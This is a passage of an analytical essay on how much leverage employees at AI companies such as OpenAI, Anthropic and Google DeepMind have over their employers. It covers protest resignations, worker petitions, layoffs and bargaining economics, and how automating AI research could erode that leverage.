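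Suppose slowing down alone would cost Anthropic $200 billion, because OpenAI would overtake it, while slowing down with its competitors would cost $20 billion. If the public's reaction threatened Anthropic with a loss of $50 billion, it would refuse to slow down alone but accept a joint slowdown. These figures are invented, but a gap like this would explain why executives who agreed with much of what Coxon said could go on training new models. He needed to persuade governments, which can impose the same limit on every company, more than he needed to persuade Amodei.

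Outsiders also have to know what to ask for. A *Fortune* reporter complained that such posts leave people anxious and unsure what to do next (Fortune, 2026). Coxon had proposals, but most people probably remembered only the prediction. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, was more concrete when he resigned a few weeks later. He argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

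### The case for leaving

On 5 October *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. 不懂经 (2026) observes in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese account of the interviews, that these people had known about the dangers when they joined, and that some had joined because of them. They left because they had lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Amodei gave much the same reason for leaving OpenAI in 2020.

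Some employees had tried voice. Managers listened carefully and promised to change things, but did nothing. The companies also justified taking risks now by promising to do good later, and managers could keep putting that off.

Others left because they could do their work better elsewhere. Someone studying how AI will affect jobs, for example, may reach conclusions that an AI company would rather not publish. Former employees have also gone into independent auditing, at AVERI for example, because they do not think companies should audit themselves. They have stopped trying to persuade their employer and are helping to build institutions that could constrain it.

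Coxon had a more direct reason to resign. At first, he told the magazine, the job felt like any other mathematical research and he could leave the strategy to others. By the end he was afraid of the models he was about to help train. A pretraining researcher who fears the models adds to the danger by staying, however much he argues with colleagues. Because Coxon left the industry, his skills did not go to a competitor, unlike in May, when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

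One of the eight described the steps of leaving as not wanting to take part, resigning, probably telling everyone, and then having no idea what to do.

### The case for staying

The choice looks different to someone whose job is to make the models safer. If Hubinger left, the models would keep improving and Anthropic would lose the head of its alignment research. Some people join for similar reasons. Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, which nobody can do in quite the same way from outside the company. Hirschman's warning still applies to this kind of reasoning.

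Staff who stay can also speak publicly. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that he expected many colleagues would do the same. Unlike Coxon, he did not have to give anything up to make his statement. But Coxon could resign from Anthropic only once, while Thomas can repeat his statement with the authority of someone who still sees the unreleased models.

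This freedom depends on the employer. Several people at Anthropic endorsed a former colleague's attack on the company, and there is no sign that it punished them. OpenAI said the three employees it dismissed had broken its trust by mishandling information, but Curi took the dismissals as a signal that the company would tolerate only limited dissent.

Curi provides the best evidence that staying can work. An investor in OpenAI told Axios that the heads of AI companies had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's later attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. One source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. The source was hostile and had reason to exaggerate, and executives were also responding to public anger, but a company's opponents do not usually overstate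 its employees' power.

CNN's report of 16 September gives both groups a reason to act soon. Staff told the network that their leverage would fall as AI became better at training and improving itself. One researcher who had recently left a leading company thought that models would be able to replace many of the people who might now object. If so, a researcher who stays quiet to gain influence later may have less of it when she wants to use it.

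Coxon urged other researchers to use the moment to "call for different conditions", and not to keep their heads down on the grounds that "it's happening anyway". This was a request for voice, and he did not ask them to resign. His former colleagues were best placed to act on the request.

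## Other explanations for the change in leverage since 2018

Coxon wanted his former colleagues to demand different conditions, but AI staff seem to have less leverage than Google's employees had in 2018. The disputes that suggest this are a biased sample, because people remember the dramatic ones. People outside a company don't hear about it when one engineer objects to a plan, whether the company quietly drops the plan or ignores her.

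Studies of tech workers in general cover many more cases. None gives a success rate, but they help test the competing explanations for the decline.

### Beyond the famous cases

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them. They asked whether the engineers had ever felt ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on, and what happened next. Military uses were the most common concern, followed by privacy. Only one interviewee worked for a big technology company at the time.

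Small objections fared better than large ones, as the idea of concession cost would predict. An engineer who noticed an error in simulations of construction cranes got a prompt investigation. Another, who disliked a payday lender's whole business, saw no point in threatening to resign because he expected the founders to answer, "Alright, leave, I guess."

Ultimatums had mixed results. One engineer refused to release a rushed update to hospital software, and his managers reconsidered it. A contractor who resigned later heard that the client had cancelled the project. But another engineer turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wished he had taken the job and done it badly. Debts, dependants and work visas made people slower to act. One interviewee felt free to act partly because he had received life insurance money after his father's death.

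The survey ran from May to August 2022, before the industry's largest layoffs. Many of these engineers felt powerless even though jobs were then fairly easy to find. But they had volunteered for a study of ethical concerns, so their answers cannot show how often engineers in general get their way.

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, searched American newspapers for protests by staff at Google and Microsoft. Of the 11,859 articles found, 154 were relevant, and they described 153 actions. Leaks to the press made up 22% of these, petitions and similar internal protests another 22%, and lawsuits 16%. The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s.

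Abdalla writes that successes have become rarer, but bases this on a contrast between famous victories, such as Maven, and later campaigns. The study counts employees' actions and doesn't measure whether they succeeded. Abdalla acknowledges that even the fall in the number of actions could partly reflect a drop in newspaper coverage.

A handful of current and former activists at the two companies also compared the risks and impact of 37 tactics for Abdalla. They thought resigning in protest was much more effective than resigning quietly, and only a little riskier. They rated strikes high in both impact and risk. These are the opinions of at most eight people, but they are consistent with Barry's point that a noisy exit is quite different from a silent one.

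In a third study, *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) built a data set of activism among American tech professionals and used regression analysis to test whether campaigns about social issues were linked to later campaigns about pay and conditions. Social activism made labour activism at the same company more likely six months to a year later. They attribute this to campaigning together, which builds trust among employees and brings them into conflict with management.

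DeepMind's staff followed a similar path more slowly, from a letter about military contracts in 2024 to a union campaign. A failed petition can therefore still strengthen later voice. But unhappy employees might have organised over pay anyway, and the study measures whether they organised, not whether they won.

*Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) classifies 150 actions over ethical issues up to 2021. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions and only 11 were protest strikes. One success it describes is a December 2016 pledge by 2,843 tech workers not to help build a register of Muslims in the United States. Before the pledge, Twitter was the only large technology company that had publicly refused to help. Google, Apple, Microsoft and several others publicly refused afterwards.

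Employees at several companies used voice together here, as they did without success against the Pentagon in 2026. But in this case the government never went ahead with a register, so the companies had no contract to give up.

Most of this research comes from people who sympathise with the organisers. For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 organisers at 28 workplaces and decided not to publish some results that employers could use against unions. That was considerate to the interviewees, but the published evidence may leave out some of the movement's weaknesses as a result.

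Even a reliable success rate could mislead, because it depends on what employees ask for. Suppose they win 60% of the demands that would cost the company little and 10% of those that would cost it a lot. If half of their demands are low-cost, they win 35% overall. If only a fifth are, they win 20%, although their chance of winning any particular demand is the same as before. This could explain some of the apparent decline since 2018, because refusing a military contract became much more expensive once the government began to punish companies for it.

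### Layoffs since 2022

Technology companies cut more than half a million jobs between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2025, according to the *Washington Post* report *Big Tech takes a harder line against worker activism, political dissent*, carried in the Daily Herald. Advertisements for software developers and similar jobs fell more than twice as fast as those for other office work. The cuts continued, with more than 150,000 in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*.

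Layoffs make both conditions for a successful threat to leave harder to meet. An engineer with fewer places to go is less likely to carry out her threat, and a company can replace her more easily when thousands of others are looking for work. Layoffs can also remove union organisers. Jacobin's *Reckoning With the Failures of Tech Worker Organizing* (2026) describes a union drive at Twitter that collapsed in 2022 after Elon Musk bought the company and dismissed half the staff, including many on teams where the union had organisers.

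JS Tan, who co-wrote the study of labour activism, and Clarissa Redwine were involved in that drive. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), they say that tech organising probably reached its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025. Google employees told the *Post* that the company's message boards were remarkably quiet when it dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, which fits that timing.

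Tan also believes that companies deliberately cut diversity and AI ethics teams to weaken their staff. This is hard to prove, because those teams also cost money and bring in little revenue.

OpenAI's employees won the largest victory of all in November 2023, during the layoffs, which counts against layoffs as an explanation. Layoffs also cannot explain why researchers with offers from several companies in 2025 got more money but no visible change in policy. They probably explain the caution of ordinary engineers much better than the failures of people every laboratory wanted to hire.

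Layoffs can also give employees a reason to organise. In July 2026, more than 4,500 Google workers petitioned for guaranteed severance pay and the option of taking it as extended paid leave. According to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026), Alphabet had laid off more than 14,000 people since the start of 2023, while its operating income in the latest quarter had risen by 30% to $39.7 billion.

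The union says that Google has offered voluntary exit packages, one of the petition's demands, to more than 70,000 workers since the campaign began. If the campaign led to these offers, they affected far more people than most of what Google's staff have won since 2018. But a company that wants fewer employees may prefer that they leave voluntarily anyway, so Google probably gave up little. Google was also responding to voice by paying people to exit. Employees with good offers elsewhere can most easily accept a package, so some of those with the most leverage may leave.

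### Growth in headcount

The share of staff who signed fell from about 5% for the Maven letter to about 0.5% for the 2026 joint letter. These figures imply that the workforce grew from roughly 80,000 to 200,000, which accounts for a factor of 2.5 in this tenfold decline. The remaining factor of four comes from a drop in the number of signatures.

A larger workforce may also be less united, as Belfield suspected in 2020. But Widder and colleagues doubt that AI workers were ever as united as Belfield thought. None of the AI workers they interviewed considered themselves organised or mentioned belonging to a shared AI culture.

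The size of the protest cannot explain why the 2024 DeepMind letter failed, since about 5% of the staff signed it, as with the Maven letter. It cannot explain the July petition either, which received more signatures than the Maven letter did, at a company more than twice as large.

### Managers' experience with protest

Google's leaders seemed surprised by their employees in 2018, but have since had eight years to prepare. Boag and colleagues note that in 2019 Google hired IRI Consultants, a firm known for helping employers avoid unions. Google later closed many of the internal forums that employees had used to organise.

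Abdalla adds that companies now write contracts with clauses that bar them from cancelling under pressure from their workers. Such a clause raises the concession cost by whatever the company would owe for breaking the contract. It also lets managers say that the decision is out of their hands. Employees then have to object before the company signs, which is difficult if, as with Maven, they don't know about the negotiations.

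Microsoft seems to have become less tolerant too. In 2020 it sold its stake in an Israeli facial recognition company after protests by employees and activists. In 2025 it dismissed two employees who interrupted a company event by shouting about its work for Israel. The two protests are not quite comparable, since interrupting an event is more disruptive than signing a letter.

American law gives political protesters little protection. Law360's *Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections For Political Protest* reports that an attorney at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, thought Microsoft had acted lawfully when it dismissed the organisers of a protest over Gaza. Employees who campaign together about their own working conditions have stronger legal protection, which is another reason why a petition about layoffs might attract more signatures than one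 about the Pentagon.

A company's experience with staff protests doesn't reliably predict whether it will concede. Microsoft had dealt with few by June 2018 but kept its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Google had dealt with more than almost any other company by the time Sofia Liguori resigned, yet it promised not to enforce its ban on criticism. How much each company stood to lose by conceding explains both decisions better.

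Employees have also learned. Abdalla points out that they have set up lasting organisations and networks across companies, so dismissing one activist is less likely to end a campaign.

### Spending on computing power

The leading AI companies now spend far more on computing power than on staff. This could weaken employees' leverage by making the companies more dependent on investors and processor suppliers. Starting a company is also a weaker outside option than it was for Anthropic's founders in 2021, because researchers who want to train a leading model need someone to pay for the computers.

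But expensive computers can also make a few people much harder to replace. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training a model over 100 days, or $10 million a day. If a researcher's departure leaves the processors idle for three days, the company loses $30 million, twenty times the invented replacement cost of $1.5 million. Most employees could leave without delaying anything, so spending on computers probably widens the gap in leverage between a few researchers and everyone else.

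A company that is spending billions on processors has good reason to pay tens of millions to someone who can use them well, which helps explain Meta's offers to researchers in 2025. Those offers would be very strange if computing power had made researchers unimportant.

OpenAI's staff also won in 2023, when the company depended on Microsoft for its computers, but Microsoft was on their side. AI companies' need for computing power gives suppliers and investors more influence, which helps employees when the suppliers and investors agree with them and presumably hurts employees otherwise.

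### How automation could raise leverage and then destroy it

Software already makes strikes less effective, because it keeps running when its developers stop working. Engineers at the *New York Times* went on strike on Election Day but failed to disrupt the newspaper's operations, according to *Jacobin*. AI that can do research would weaken employees further, because a company could also develop new products without them.

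At first, however, AI should give the researchers it helps more leverage. Suppose a research project is worth $50,000 to a company and takes a researcher 100 hours, 80 of which she spends writing code. Each hour of her work is worth $500. If AI takes over the coding at almost no cost, she can finish a project in 20 hours, and each hour is worth $2,500. If the company loses her for a month, it now misses out on five times as many projects as before.

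The same invented numbers show what happens as AI improves:

| What AI can do | Hours the researcher spends on a project | Value of an hour of her work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | $500 |
| The coding | 20 | $2,500 |
| The coding and most of the analysis | 5 | $10,000 |
| Everything, with the last five hours' work costing $1,000 in computing | 5, or none | $200 |

The employee's work becomes more valuable as long as the company cannot finish a project without her. Once AI can do the last part acceptably, an hour of her time saves the company only $200 of computing, however valuable the project is.

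In Nash's formula, the early stages raise V, the value she and the company produce together, while f, what the company would get without her, stays low. The last stage raises f almost to V. Her outside option gets worse at about the same time, because other companies can use similar AI and no longer need her either. She would then lose more by leaving, and her employer would lose almost nothing.

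The example assumes that the company wants as many projects as it can get. If it has only enough processors for the experiments it already runs, AI that does the coding lets the company produce the same results with a fifth of the researchers. Researchers' leverage would then fall at the first stage, without rising beforehand.

Automation will also affect some employees long before others. Someone who mostly writes routine code may become easy to replace while a colleague who decides which experiments to run is still becoming more valuable. Petitions need large numbers of signatures, so staff could lose much of their collective leverage even while pay for a few researchers keeps rising.

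### How close is AI to replacing researchers?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company attributed the unusually strong performance of one recent model to more computing power and organisational investment.

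DeepMind therefore still needed people, as in the middle rows of the table, but the 88% figure does not show how many. If one engineer could steer ten changes in the time it once took to write one, a company could manage with far fewer engineers even if every change needed a human. The figure also counts all changes equally, so the 12% that needed nobody may have been mostly trivial.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the last stage soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published in November, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast for AI that could replace the best researchers had given only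 even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. DeepMind's report gives evidence to the contrary, but both could be right if some companies are further ahead than others. The forecast changed a lot in one update, so it could change again.

Employees may begin to lose leverage before AI can do their work. Suppose losing a researcher costs a company $3 million for each year it goes without someone as good. If the company expects to need someone like her for four years, her departure costs $12 million. If it expects AI to match her in one year, her departure costs only $3 million, and managers have less reason to give her what she wants. But managers who think the next year will decide which company leads the industry might pay far more than that to keep her through it.

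But automation cannot explain the employees' defeats of 2024 and early 2025. Google dismissed the Nimbus protesters and dropped its pledge on weapons when AI was still a long way from replacing its researchers.

### Keeping expertise from the employer

Employees may try to protect their leverage by sharing less of what they know. *Labor as Capital*, a working paper co-written by the Harvard economist Zoë Cullen, studies this with a survey, a randomised experiment and economic theory. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, workers may change how much they share when they understand that information they give to AI could later strengthen their employer's position.

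The only engineer who understands an old system is expensive to replace. If an AI assistant records her meetings and learns how she solves problems, some of her firm-specific knowledge becomes the company's property, and she may have helped make herself cheaper to replace. A group of former Oracle employees say the company used them to train AI systems and then laid them off, according to Tech Policy Press.

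An employee who withholds knowledge stays and says nothing, so she is using neither exit nor voice in the usual sense. Withholding resembles what Rusbult and Farrell called neglect, except that the employee may be working as hard as ever. It also has a free-rider problem. One person's silence achieves little if the AI can learn the same things from her colleagues' records, so each employee may as well use the convenient tool.

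The Harvard summary advises companies to discuss these fears openly and give workers more control over how their data is used. That would give slightly more leverage to employees whose knowledge is hard to get any other way. Researchers at AI companies are in a more awkward position because their job is to improve the AI, so they could hardly withhold their expertise from it without refusing to work.

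### Are AI workers near the peak of their power?

In May 2026 Lovely argued that AI workers' power was near its peak. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and if they succeed they can replace their most expensive employees with processors. Lovely told researchers that "your leverage goes away first, then ours", and urged them to use their leverage while they had it. He expected full automation of research to take longer than some people in the industry predicted.

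The part of this claim about replacement cost is plausible. Companies were bidding more for researchers in 2025 and 2026 than ever before, and DeepMind's figures suggest that human work was still necessary. If the AI Futures Project is right, that could change within about a year.

But employees can be hard to replace and still be unable to get a company to change its policy. If their power is judged by what they have won, it peaked much earlier, either in 2018, when Google gave up Maven, or in 2023, when OpenAI's staff brought back Altman. Lovely thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign contracts with the Pentagon, but Google and OpenAI had both signed by the time he wrote, despite their employees' letters.

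Lovely could answer that staff had hardly used their power. The signatories of those letters did not threaten to resign or strike, and nobody knows what Google would have done if 600 of them had. His claim is therefore best read as being about what employees could achieve if they acted together, which is hard to test until they try. He claims less on the largest question, as he does not expect AI workers to turn their employers away from automating human work.

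Some kinds of influence, such as Coxon's, may also outlast employees' ability to threaten a damaging departure. An employee whom AI could replace would still know things that outsiders don't. But a company with far fewer human employees would have fewer such witnesses and could more easily work out which of them had spoken to a journalist.

The AI Futures Project's forecast also depends on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. The employees who asked the American government in July 2026 to help make a slowdown possible will also keep their own leverage for longer if they succeed.
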